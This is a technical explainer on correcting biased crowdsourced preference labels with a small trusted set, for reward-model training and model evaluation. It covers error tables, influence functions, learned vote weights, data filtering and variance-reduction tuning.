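A human vote also depends on who gave it. An AI judge can report a probability or vote many times on the same pair, and Xia and colleagues note that averaging several verdicts removes some of the random error from the correction. A developer can do the same with people by collecting more crowd votes on the double-labelled pairs and averaging them. Suppose half the variance of 0.25 in the running example comes from chance in who voted. Five crowd votes per pair would then reduce the variance to 0.15 and the standard error from 1.6 to 1.2 points. This would take 4,000 extra crowd votes, which may cost less than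 the several hundred trusted labels needed for the same improvement. The extra voters must come from the same crowd, or their average error will differ from the error the developer wants to remove.

Finally, a developer can keep using the same version of an AI judge, but a product's users change. The error measured in votes from March may differ from the error in votes from September, after new users have arrived and the assistant's answers have changed.

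### Modelling the errors instead

A developer can estimate how often each correct label turns into each wrong one, instead of subtracting an average error. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) call their version of this method the gold loss correction in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*. They first train a model to predict the labels the unreliable source would give. They run it on the trusted examples and average its predictions separately for each correct label, which produces a table of error rates. They then train a second model to predict the correct labels. For the unreliable data, they use the table to convert this model's predictions into predictions of the unreliable source's labels, then compare those with the recorded labels. For the trusted data, they compare the model's predictions with the labels directly.

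This procedure doesn't need double-labelled examples, because the first model fills in the missing unreliable labels. It assumes that, once the content of an example is known, the correct label gives no further help in predicting the unreliable one. With double-labelled pairs, a developer can count the errors instead. In the running example:

| | Crowd chooses longer | Crowd chooses shorter |
|---|---|---|
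| **Trusted raters choose longer** | 85% | 15% |
| **Trusted raters choose shorter** | 38% | 62% |

If the trusted raters would choose the longer answer in a share q of all pairs, the crowd should choose it in a share 0.85q + 0.38(1 − q). Setting this equal to the crowd's 64% gives q ≈ 55%, close to the 54% from subtraction.

A simpler model uses the overall error rate of 26% for all pairs. The equation becomes 0.74q + 0.26(1 − q) = 0.64, which gives q = 79%. The correction has moved the estimate up from 64%, even though the trusted raters chose the longer answer only 53% of the time. With a single error rate, the model treats the crowd's lean toward length as a weakened version of an even stronger true preference, so it amplifies the bias it was meant to remove.

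Separate rates for longer and shorter answers fix this example but may still be too crude. The crowd might strongly favour an answer three times as long as the other but ignore a difference of one sentence. The table would then correct the first kind of pair too little and the second too much. The developer could make a separate table for each range of lengths, but would have to estimate each one from fewer trusted pairs.

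Pham and colleagues' experiments show that assuming the wrong kind of error can make results worse. They tested label smoothing, which allows for a fixed rate of random mistakes, on two sets of labels that were each wrong about 20% of the time. Smoothing raised the PickScore from 21.49 to 21.62 when the mistakes were random, but lowered it from 21.71 to 21.64 when they came from the AI judge. The judge's mistakes had a pattern, because it stuck closely to the artistic style in the prompt, while people often favoured a realistic image even when it ignored part of the request. DeDPO beat smoothing both times, but with random mistakes its score of 21.72 was still below the 21.76 from human labels alone.

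When the error table does fit, a few trusted labels can greatly reduce a model's error. Hendrycks and colleagues took film-review sentences labelled positive or negative and reversed a share of the labels, ranging from none to all. With 5% of the data trusted, or roughly 390 sentences, their method had an average error of 25%, compared with 45% for a model trained on the trusted sentences alone and 50% for one trained on everything without correction. On small photographs in ten categories, again with 5% trusted, the method reduced the average error from 53% to 7% when the errors followed a fixed table. It reduced the error less, from 27% to 22%, when a weak classifier supplied the wrong labels, so that errors varied from example to example.

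### Borrowing a bias estimate

Survey researchers rarely have answers from the same people to both a good survey and a bad one. Sen and Lahiri (2026), in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys*, instead estimate the bias with data from other surveys. They use the six Pew surveys from 2021, in which some opt-in respondents answered "yes" to almost everything.

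Sen and Lahiri first weighted one opt-in survey by age, gender, race, education and region. Its typical error (root mean square) on 12 yes/no questions was still 7.5 percentage points. The largest error was 22 points, for reported food stamp use among people aged 18 to 29. For each question and age group, they then calculated the average gap between the two other opt-in surveys and two of the random samples, and subtracted it from the first survey's result. This reduced the typical error to 4.3 points, and no error among the youngest group was larger than about 9 points.

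Sen and Lahiri could not have estimated the gap from the same two surveys they wanted to combine. If an opt-in survey gives 64% and a separate random sample gives 53%, subtracting the 11-point gap from 64% just returns 53%, so the opt-in survey adds no information. Pairs that both groups judged avoid this problem, because we can use the crowd's votes to see how the double-labelled sample differs from the full set. Sen and Lahiri instead get their extra information by assuming that different opt-in surveys share the same bias.

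They also averaged the corrected opt-in result with the remaining random sample, giving more weight to whichever had less random error. With all 4,912 people in that sample, the combined error was 3.2 points, slightly worse than the 3.1 from the random sample alone. Combining reduced the error from 6.3 to 5.4 points when they cut the sample to 500 people, and from 10.4 to 7.9 when they cut it to 100. But the bias estimate still relied on about 10,000 people from the other two random samples, so the last result does not show how well the method works with only 100 trusted respondents.

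A developer could copy this approach by measuring the crowd's bias carefully once and applying the estimate to later data that has few trusted labels. The surveys all ran within a few weeks of each other and used similar panels, so a shared bias was plausible. A shared bias is less plausible for votes on a new assistant whose answers are longer, or flattering in a different way.

### Rankings from adaptively chosen pairs

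Public comparison sites deliberately violate the requirement for a simple random sample. They choose which two models to show a visitor partly based on earlier votes, for example to separate two models with nearly equal scores. Even so, human votes may leave the rankings very uncertain. Sargent and colleagues cite a mathematics leaderboard from October 2026 on which the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

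PP-Rank uses an AI judge for the cheap labels and treats visitors' votes as the trusted ones, so it doesn't correct for selection bias among the visitors. The judge first predicts the winner for every pair of models on a large pool of prompts. PP-Rank then corrects these predictions using the differences between the visitors' votes and the judge's predictions, dividing each difference by the probability that the site would show that pair of models at that moment. Without this division, the pairs that the site showed most often would have too much influence, and when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit perfectly, two sites with identical visitors could arrive at different rankings even with unlimited votes.

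The site therefore has to record these probabilities and keep them above some minimum. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of showing a pair of models shrinks toward zero, estimates of that pair's win rate improve more slowly than usual as votes accumulate. Even an excellent judge can't remove this limit, because individual votes vary in ways that no judge can predict. But a good judge lets the site show expensive or unpopular models less often without losing precision. In experiments with synthetic data, this reduced the cost of evaluation by up to 53%. In tests that combined real prompts and answers with partly simulated data, PP-Rank also gave narrower confidence intervals than human votes alone and settled more of the ranking.

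## Using the trusted set to weight or remove crowd examples in training

A loss correction subtracts the crowd's estimated error during training. A developer can instead leave the crowd's labels alone and change how much each one counts. If ℓᵢ is the reward model's loss on pair i, training then minimises:

Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ

A crowd vote gains weight in training if learning from it improves the model's predictions on the trusted set, and loses weight if it makes them worse. A weight of 0 removes the vote. Survey weights, by contrast, depend on who voted. Weighting votes by their effect on the model has an advantage over subtraction because the trusted raters and the crowd don't need to have judged the same pairs.

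In the running example, giving every vote for a longer answer a weight of 0.66 moves the crowd's 64% to the corrected 54%:

(0.64 × 0.66) / (0.64 × 0.66 + 0.36) ≈ 54%

Lowering the weight of every crowd vote for the longer answer gets the average right, but it discounts good votes along with bad ones. On the 1,000 double-labelled pairs, the trusted raters agreed with 450 of the crowd's 630 votes for the longer answer. Ideally, only the other 180 would lose weight. Weighting also can't help where the crowd is unanimous. If every crowd rater picks the longer answer whenever it is three times as long, there are no opposing votes to count more heavily.

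### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Statisticians introduced the idea in the 1970s, and Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply it to reward models. The influence of pair i on the trusted loss is:

−(∇L)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

The last term, ∇ℓᵢ, is the gradient of the loss on pair i. Training on the pair moves the model's parameters in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the loss on the whole crowd set curves, and so how much the other votes limit that movement. Multiplying by its inverse gives the change in the parameters. Multiplying that change by the first term, ∇L, the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, gives the change in the trusted loss. A positive result means that giving the pair more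 weight would make the model worse at predicting the trusted labels.

Take again the crude reward model that gives every longer answer the same lead. The crowd's votes teach it to predict a 64% win rate for the longer answer, against 53% among the trusted raters. The gradient of the trusted loss is 0.64 − 0.53 = 0.11, and the curvature is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.23. A vote for the longer answer has a gradient of −0.36 and a vote for the shorter one has a gradient of 0.64, so their influences are:

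- longer: −0.11 × (1/0.23) × (−0.36) = +0.17
- shorter: −0.11 × (1/0.23) × 0.64 = −0.31

Every vote for a longer answer gets the same bad score, including the 450 that the trusted raters agree with. A real reward model processes the text of both answers, so its scores can separate good votes from bad ones much better, but only using features it has learned.

Calculating H exactly is impossible for a large model. The reward model that Min and colleagues used had 42 million trainable parameters, so H would have more than a quadrillion entries. They approximated the inverse of H and compressed each pair's gradient to about 65,000 numbers.

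### Finding biased labels

To test the scores, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset of helpfulness judgments and planted errors in them. They reversed 6.56% of the labels in one version to favour the longer answer, and 4.17% in another to favour the more flattering answer, as rated by two language models. The trusted set for length contained 2,629 pairs in which the shorter answer had won, and the one for flattery contained 171 pairs in which the less flattering answer had won. The researchers built both trusted sets from other labels in the same dataset, keeping those that went against the bias, and did not have better-qualified raters judge the pairs.

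A reversed pair had a worse influence score than an unreversed one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with 50% by chance. Scores based on the model's confidence, or on a pair's similarity to the trusted pairs, reached at most 62% and 59%. About 50 trusted pairs were enough to get nearly the full benefit for length, and about 100 for flattery.

Scores this accurate still produce many false alarms when most labels are right. To catch 80% of the reversed length labels, a developer would have to flag about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only about one in seven of those would be a planted error. Some of the others may have been genuine mistakes, so the researchers also ran the method on the original labels. Four annotators, two of whom were authors of the study, judged the 100 pairs with the worst scores and 100 random pairs without seeing the original labels:

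| | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst scores, length** | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| **Random pairs, length** | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| **Worst scores, flattery** | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| **Random pairs, flattery** | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The scores are useful for deciding which labels to check. They are much less suitable for automatic correction, because reversing the 100 worst length labels would fix 47 and introduce 38 errors.

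Min and colleagues did try automatic correction on the data with planted errors. They reversed the labels with the worst scores, retrained the reward model, and measured its accuracy separately on pairs that the shorter answer had won and pairs that the longer one had won:

| Training labels | Shorter answer won | Longer answer won |
|---|---|---|
| **With planted errors** | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| **Worst 9.84% reversed** | 64.1% | 38.1% |
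| **Original labels** | 58.5% | 41.8% |

The model improved on the first group and got worse on the second. Across both groups, these figures give an accuracy of 47% before the correction and 49% after it, no better than guessing. Even the original labels gave only 49%, so this is weak evidence about how the correction would affect a good reward model. The results were better in the flattery version. Accuracy rose from 56% to 72% where the less flattering answer had won and fell from 74% to 68% where the more flattering one had, an overall gain of about 6 points.

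A developer can also use the scores to teach raters. In a simulation, an "expert" and a "non-expert" combined the same four ratings of each answer, such as correctness and verbosity, but prioritized them differently. The researchers compared the non-expert's most helpful and most harmful labels and adjusted the non-expert's priorities to match the difference. The two had agreed on about 73% of labels, and the adjustment raised agreement by 15.8%. Unlike the simulated raters, real raters may disagree about how correct an answer is, and they would have to work out from examples what to change.

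### Learning a weight for every vote

Influence scores describe the effect of a small change to an already trained model. Once a developer acts on them, the model changes and the scores go out of date. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the examples' weights repeatedly while the model trains.

Their method has two nested loops. All votes start with a weight of 1. The inner loop trains the reward model on the weighted votes for a stretch, typically a tenth or a twentieth of a full training run. The outer loop then calculates gᵢ, the rate at which the trusted loss at the end of that stretch would change if vote i had counted slightly more. In the basic version, it updates each weight by a small step, η:

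new wᵢ = max(0, old wᵢ − η gᵢ)

The inner loop continues with the new weights. After each full run, the method resets the reward model to its starting point, keeps the weights, and begins again, usually for a total of five to ten runs or more. Calculating gᵢ requires tracing the effect of each vote through every training step in the stretch. Some earlier methods traced it through only one step, which takes less compute. Driss and colleagues found that this shortcut worked much worse, and they suggest it may explain some of the past failures of learned weights.

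The crowd set consisted of 155,577 votes from Arena, also known as Chatbot Arena. The researchers also had 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to relabel the crowd set, and its labels matched the users' votes 68% of the time. All seven authors are affiliated with Arena or the firm Hiddenweights, so they have a commercial interest in showing that noisy votes can become valuable training data.

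They used two trusted sets. The STEM set has 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and code, with another 6,796 for testing. Its labels come from annotators with relevant degrees or software experience, and from mathematics problems with a known correct answer. The "Expert" set has 3,000 pairs, with 547 for testing. Despite its name, it contains Arena users' own votes on sophisticated, specialised prompts, which make up about 5.5% of the site's votes. Weighting the crowd data toward this set changes which prompts matter most, but the judgements still come from Arena users.

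With the STEM set as the target, learned weights reduced the loss on the test pairs from 0.6631 to 0.5572. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so the reward model had learned very little about these pairs from the unweighted votes. Weighting raised the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct choice from 52% to 57%, which is still far from reliable.

The method could reduce the loss just by giving more weight to votes about mathematics and code, even if those votes are no better judged, because the STEM set differs from the crowd set in its prompts as well as its judges. The researchers also replaced the separate weight for each vote with a formula that calculates the weight from numerical summaries of the prompt and the two answers. The formula has only 4,609 adjustable numbers, however many votes there are, and uses no information about the voter. It worked about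 as well as separate weights, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from finding the right kinds of pairs rather than singling out careless voters.

The formula also reduces the computation the method needs. Learning separate weights for 77,000 votes took 58 hours of GPU time to reach a loss of 0.635, even with a small reward model of half a billion parameters. The researchers therefore learned the weights on the small model and reused them to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All three did better with the weights than without them. This was still true when the researchers learned the formula on about 45,000 Arena votes and applied it to the full set, most of which they hadn't used to learn it.

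### Bots, AI labels and the alternative of training on trusted pairs

The bot votes tested whether the method could detect bad data that wasn't labeled as bad. The researchers mixed the 10,000 bot votes with between 10,000 and 100,000 ordinary ones and used the Expert set as the target. Without weights, the bot votes could make the reward model worse, especially when they made up a large share of the total. Learned weights restored the model's performance in almost all cases, and the weights on the bot votes gradually fell during training.

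Mixing in Gemini's labels had a similar result. Without weights, adding 110,000 Gemini labels to 45,000 human votes gave a worse model than the votes alone, but with weights the mixture gave the best model. Both the target and the test again consisted of Arena votes, so Gemini's labels counted as bad only when they failed to predict what Arena users like. Where Gemini's labels were more accurate than the users' votes, the method would have treated them as errors.

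A developer with 6,796 trusted pairs could also simply train on them. Driss and colleagues compared three ways to use the STEM pairs alongside 33,000 Arena votes: adding them all to the training data, using them all as the target for learning weights, or using 250 as the target and adding the rest to the training data. The last option had the lowest test loss at every trusted-set size, from about 1,700 to 6,796 pairs. They present this as an improvement over fine-tuning, but they describe the first option as ordinary training on both kinds of data, and none of the three options trains on the trusted pairs alone. Still, the result suggests that a few hundred trusted pairs may be enough to set the weights, so the developer can use the rest for training.

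The method can also overfit. It has 155,577 separate weights and 3,000 trusted pairs, or about 52 weights per trusted label. When the researchers used the Expert set with all the Arena votes, the first few updates improved the loss on the test pairs, but later updates improved only the loss on the trusted pairs. They used another 100 pairs to decide when to stop.

The trusted standard can also be a ranking of language models. In one experiment, the researchers chose weights for the training votes so that the reward model's average scores would rank language models in the same order as Arena's votes do. On language models left out of the training, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95, compared with 0.88 when the weights were chosen to reduce the ordinary loss on trusted pairs. The ranking was useful only for weighting votes, since training the reward model directly on it had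 worked worse than ordinary training.

### Skywork's 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger effort by the company Skywork AI, which kept 26 million of 40 million public preference pairs. The company kept or removed each pair instead of weighting it, starting from a small "gold" set that people had checked.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model and tested it on the gold pairs. They then found unchecked pairs similar to those it got wrong or predicted with low confidence, and had several language models label them. The prompt for each new pair included similar gold pairs with their human labels to guide the language models. No people took part in the second stage. One filter kept a pair if its existing label agreed with a reward model trained only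 on gold pairs, and also with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

The best model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters. It averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unsorted pairs to the initial data did not improve the model, but adding sorted pairs did.

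Human filtering helped most. In a test of a single round, it raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. Showing the models similar gold pairs added 0.9 points to their gain. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. Giving them notes on what a good answer should contain increased the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines, code execution and other AI tools increased it to 3.2. For questions with a checkable answer, a developer may therefore gain more from giving trusted raters better tools than from hiring more of them.

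### When most of the crowd is unreliable

Most of these methods assume that the crowd's votes are at least somewhat informative on average. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies what a trusted set can do when most of the crowd is careless or hostile. A manager wants to find the best items in a large collection and can personally rate a few of them. A share α of the raters is reliable, and the rest may answer however they like, even working together to deceive the manager.

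The reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so their ratings form one large group with a common pattern. If they make up a fraction α of all raters, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. The manager compares a few of their own ratings with each group's and picks the group that matches best. Two raters seldom rate the same items, so the algorithm has to find the groups by looking for a small number of patterns that together explain all the ratings.

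If the manager wants the top share β of the items, with an average quality within ε of the best possible on a scale from 0 to 1, the manager must rate roughly this many items:

log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

The number of items the manager must rate does not depend on the size of the collection. If there are as many raters as items, neither does each rater's workload, but it is roughly 1/(βα³ε⁴), which can be very large. Suppose half the raters are reliable and the manager wants the top half of the items to within 0.2. Ignoring constant factors, the manager rates about 150 items and each rater about 10,000. If only a fifth of raters are reliable, each rater must rate about 156,000. Steinhardt and colleagues think the raters' workload can probably be reduced, while the manager's is close to the minimum in some cases.

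Some trusted ratings are necessary if fewer than half the raters are reliable. The unreliable raters could copy the reliable raters' pattern but shuffle the items, and no one could tell from the ratings alone which group was honest.

The proof assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and roughly share the manager's ranking. If the crowd raters share a preference for long answers, the first assumption fails, and possibly the second. These raters agree with one another, so they look like a reliable group, and there may be no better group for the manager to choose.

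Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant generalise the idea in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) and call it semi-verified learning. An algorithm first uses the untrusted data to produce a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is nearly right. It then uses a few trusted examples to choose from the list. The number of trusted examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list adds a fixed number. Similar candidates can still take many examples to tell apart. For example, it takes about 215 random trusted labels to distinguish a population that prefers longer answers 53% of the time from one that prefers them 64% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way.

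*A Data Prism*, by Meister and Valiant (2017), gives a simple example. Suppose that each item is either good or bad, and that the crowd's ratings show that any two items are either both good or both bad. Then the items are either all good or all bad, and one trusted rating is enough to tell which, even for a million items.

Meister and Valiant prove that a tiny reliable minority can be enough. If each rater judges r random items and reliable raters make errors at a rate p, the reliable share has to exceed:

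1 / (2 − 2p)^r

If each rater judges ten items and there are no errors, the minimum share of reliable raters is one in 1,024. With a 10% error rate, it is about one in 357. However, the number of raters has to grow roughly as the number of items to the power r, where r is the number of ratings per rater. For 1,000 items and ten ratings each, this requires about 10³⁰ raters. With two ratings each, a million might be enough, but more than a quarter would have to be reliable.

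None of this guarantees that the approach works for reward models. Charikar and colleagues call their general bound "essentially vacuous" for a classification problem with the same kind of loss as the Bradley-Terry model, because a model that guesses at random already satisfies it. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, prove that a few trusted points can give high accuracy, but only for estimating the average of data that follow a bell curve, and computing time rises extremely fast as the permitted error shrinks. They note that the best achievable accuracy for semi-verified learning in general is still unknown. Driss and colleagues prove that choosing the right crowd examples can remove a bias that fine-tuning leaves behind. Their proof covers a simple linear model in which half the crowd's labels are correct, and it assumes an exhaustive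 search of all subsets, which their method does not perform.

### Minority views and unusual trusted sets

Meister and Valiant motivate their work with a company that has product ratings from customers of all kinds and wants to know what students like. It hires some students to rate a few products, and the algorithm uses their ratings to extract students' preferences from the full data. Everyone else's ratings count as noise, however sincere they are. If the company hired pensioners instead, the same data could yield pensioners' preferences. A developer could therefore serve several groups from one crowd set, with a small trusted set for each. With only one trusted set, the method can treat the preferences of everyone who disagrees with that set as noise.

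Filtering by agreement is especially harsh on minority preferences. In the earlier grief example, 70% of the crowd preferred a secular reply and 30% a religious one. A reward model fitted to these votes gives the secular reply a lead of 0.85. If the developer then removes every vote that disagrees with the model, only votes for the secular reply remain, and nothing in the data limits its lead. Reversing the removed votes would be worse, because it would count religious users as supporters of the secular reply. Liu and colleagues reversed some of their discarded pairs and improved their benchmark scores, but reversal makes sense only for pairs with a wrong answer, unlike this one.

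Weighting votes by their effect on the trusted loss can be gentler. If the trusted raters represent the population and also split 70 to 30, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 70%, so driving the minority's share to zero would raise it. This protection disappears if the developer records only the majority verdict on each trusted pair, or if all the trusted raters come from one group. The developer should keep every trusted rater's label and compare average vote weights across languages, age groups and kinds of prompt. If votes in one language lose half their weight, someone who knows the language should read a sample before training.

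The methods also spread any peculiarity of the trusted set across the whole crowd set. When the shorter answer won in Min and colleagues' trusted set, the planted errors had worse scores than other pairs 80% of the time. When they switched to a trusted set in which the longer answer had always won, this fell to 20%, because the method now gave worse scores to votes for short answers. With a trusted set of 145 pairs from a different dataset, in which the shorter answer again won, the figure was 62%.

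Selection can introduce a length bias even when nobody chose the trusted set by length. Driss and colleagues tested three older methods that score each vote once and keep the highest-scoring ones. Users preferred the shorter answer in 40% of pairs in the full Arena data, but in 81% of the pairs that one of these methods, TracIn, ranked in the top 10%. Models trained on the top 10% had test losses between 1.0 and 1.8, far worse than guessing, though the researchers do not claim that length caused this. Keeping 90% of the votes reduced the losses to between 0.62 and 0.64, and learned weights reduced them to 0.58.

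A small trusted set can be unrepresentative by chance. If trusted raters prefer the longer answer 53% of the time, there is a 29% chance that they will prefer it in fewer than half of 50 random pairs. If the developer then weights 100,000 crowd votes to match those 50 pairs, the reward model could learn to favour short answers. The developer can reduce this risk by limiting how far any weight can move from 1, by repeating the weighting with different random halves of the trusted set to see whether the same votes lose weight, and by holding out some trusted pairs for a final test.

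## Choosing how much weight each source gets

When crowd and trusted labels both contribute to the same estimate or model, the developer has to decide how far to rely on each. Trusted labels are few, so they leave random error, and crowd labels are biased. Statisticians compare these errors on one scale, the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value over many repetitions of the sampling:

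mean squared error = bias² + variance

In the running example, the 1,000 trusted labels are unbiased and have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so their mean squared error is about 2.5. The 100,000 crowd labels have almost no random error, but their bias of 10 points gives them a mean squared error of 100.

### Averaging the two sources

Suppose the developer averages the two results, giving the crowd's a weight of w and the trusted raters' a weight of 1 − w. Let v be the variance of the trusted result, b the crowd's bias and u the crowd's variance. If the two samples are independent, the mean squared error is:

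w²(b² + u) + (1 − w)²v

This is lowest when:

w = v / (v + b² + u)

With this weight, each source counts in proportion to 1 divided by its own mean squared error. The developer can therefore express the crowd's value as a number of trusted labels and add it to the real ones. For a yes-or-no judgment near 50%, a single label has a variance of 2,500 squared points, so the crowd is worth 2,500 / (b² + u) trusted labels:

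| Bias of 100,000 crowd votes | Worth in trusted labels | Best weight beside 1,000 trusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| **10 points** | 25 | 2% |
| **5 points** | 100 | 9% |
| **1 point** | 2,400 | 71% |
| **None** | 100,000 | 99% |

Even an unlimited number of crowd answers with a 1-point bias would be worth only 2,500 trusted labels. Elliott's *Introduction to Sampling and Weighting* expresses this relationship as n / (1 + nβ²), where n is the number of crowd answers and β is the bias in standard deviations.

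In the running example, the average moves the trusted raters' 53% to 53.3% and is about as precise as 1,025 trusted labels, so the 100,000 crowd votes add little.

Elliott and Haviland (2008), in *Use of a web-based convenience sample to supplement a probability sample*, worked out when such an average is practical. The volunteers' remaining bias should be no more than 0.1 standard deviations, which is 5 percentage points for an answer that half the population gives and 3 for one that a tenth gives. The random sample should have at least 1,000 to 10,000 people to measure that bias well enough. Collecting thousands of volunteer answers, and probably tens of thousands, must also be cheap. When the bias is at its limit, the volunteers are worth at most 100 random respondents, which adds 10% to a random sample of 1,000 and 1% to one of 10,000. The crowd's bias in the running example is twice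 the limit.

A developer who knew the bias exactly should subtract it instead, which Sen and Lahiri prove always gives a lower mean squared error. The corrected crowdsourced set would then be worth its full 100,000 labels. In practice, the developer has only an estimate of the bias, usually from the trusted labels themselves.

### Tuning the correction on double-labelled pairs

Pairs that both groups judged allow a better use of the crowd. The correction from earlier adjusts the trusted average for chance differences between those pairs and the full set, and the developer can also choose the strength of that adjustment, λ:

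estimate = trusted average + λ × (crowd average on all pairs − crowd average on double-labelled pairs)

The crowd's bias cancels out for any value of λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the crowd, and setting it to 1 gives the untuned correction. In the running example, the bracketed term is 64% − 63%, or 1 percentage point.

The best λ comes from the table of double-labelled pairs. When the crowd chose the longer answer, the trusted raters agreed in 450 of 630 cases, or 71%. When the crowd chose the shorter answer, the trusted raters still chose the longer one in 80 of 370 cases, or 22%. The difference is about 50 points, so a 1-point change in the crowd's rate should go with a change of about half a point in the trusted raters' rate. The best λ is therefore about 0.5:

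| λ | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 53.0% | 1.58 points | 1,000 |
| **0.25** | 53.25% | 1.43 points | 1,210 |
| **0.5** | 53.5% | 1.38 points | 1,300 |
| **0.75** | 53.75% | 1.44 points | 1,210 |
| **1** | 54.0% | 1.58 points | 1,000 |

The same crowd votes now add the equivalent of 300 trusted labels instead of 25. The value of λ also need not be exact, since an error of 0.25 in either direction still leaves more than two-thirds of the gain.

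Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add this tuning to prediction-powered inference. For an average, they set:

λ = covariance of trusted and cheap labels / ((1 + n/N) × variance of cheap labels)

Here n is the number of trusted labels and N is the number of items with only crowdsourced labels. The n/N term reduces λ when N is small. The same method works for a training loss, with λ multiplying the crowdsourced part.

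In one simulation, the cheap labels equalled the true values plus random noise. With little noise, the tuned method behaved like the full correction, and with a lot of noise it behaved much like using trusted labels alone. When the noise varied as much as the true values did, tuning gave clearly narrower confidence intervals than either method. By the formulas, ignoring the cheap labels and correcting fully with them have the same variance at that noise level, and a λ of 0.5 halves it. Tuning made no visible difference in a test on 1.36 million galaxy images, where the automatic classifier was already very accurate.

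### How many trusted labels the crowd can save

With the best λ and unlimited crowd votes, the trusted set becomes as informative as one that is larger by a factor of:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the running example, the two groups' labels on the same pair have a correlation ρ of 0.48, which gives a factor of 1.3. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for yes-or-no labels on a simple random sample, no other unbiased method can do better without using information about the items themselves.

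If the crowd and the experts each choose the longer answer half the time, the crowd's labels multiply the value of the trusted set by a factor that depends only on how often the two groups agree. Agreement on about 85% of pairs doubles the value, 90% multiplies it by 2.8, and 95% multiplies it by 5.3. Few crowds will agree that closely with experts on hard comparisons, since experts often disagree with one another.

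Dorner and colleagues' main result is that when an AI judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, debiasing its verdicts can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed, however many verdicts it provides. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly. A judge that marks every answer as correct is right 90% of the time, but its verdicts never vary, so they save no trusted labels. A judge that rejects every wrong answer and a ninth of the correct ones is also right 90% of the time. Its verdicts have a squared correlation of 0.44 with the truth, so each trusted label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

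Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible saving on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which includes expert comparisons of chatbot answers, it sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a verdict raised the factor on MMLU, but it stayed below 2 when the tested model was better than the judge. The earlier studies they review rarely found gains above 50%, so the 30% in the running example is not unusual.

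The factor-of-two limit does not apply when judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the tested model could in principle multiply the value of the trusted labels by up to 8. The limit also doesn't directly cover the running example, because the crowd agrees with the trusted raters on 74% of pairs, more than the 53% in which the trusted raters prefer the longer answer. The saving in that example is small because the correlation is low. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply equally to crowdworkers whose majority vote is less accurate than the model they are evaluating.

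Tuning can also make an estimate worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that it never does so in the limit of many trusted labels, but a developer has to estimate λ from however many it has. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the cost of that. For normally distributed data and unlimited cheap labels, tuning beats the trusted labels alone only if the correlation is stronger than:

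1 / √(n − 2)

The correlation threshold is 0.03 with 1,000 trusted labels, 0.10 with 100, and 0.24 with 20. If the cheap labels are worthless, tuning raises the variance by only 1% with 100 trusted labels and about 5% with 20. Preference labels are not normally distributed, but Mani and colleagues find a similar pattern for other kinds of data. A correlation of 0.48 should therefore be enough for any reasonably large trusted set, though the threshold could matter for a language with only a few dozen trusted pairs.

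A bigger concern is that confidence intervals can be too narrow. The usual formula treats λ, the weight on the crowdsourced labels, as known, so it always gives a narrower interval than the trusted labels alone, even if the crowdsourced labels are pure noise. In a test with protein data and 20 trusted labels, these intervals contained the true value 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the trusted labels alone. A developer can avoid this by splitting the trusted set in half and estimating λ on one half to use on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. Splitting also means the two sources must be more strongly correlated to give an improvement. With n trusted labels, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.14 when n is 100.

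### Accepting some bias

Every value of λ leaves the estimate unbiased, and the limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) applies only to unbiased methods. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, get around it by letting some of the cheap labels' bias back in when this reduces random error by more. Their method changes the gradient, which determines how each batch of training data adjusts the model. At each step, it combines three gradients:

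a × (trusted labels) + b × (cheap labels on other pairs) + (1 − a − b) × (cheap labels on the trusted pairs)

If a is 1, this is the tuned correction, with b in the role of λ. If a is 0 and b is 1, training uses only cheap labels. The share of the cheap labels' bias that remains is 1 − a, while b affects only random error. With plenty of cheap labels, the best values are:

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

b = (1 − a) + a × C/σ_f²

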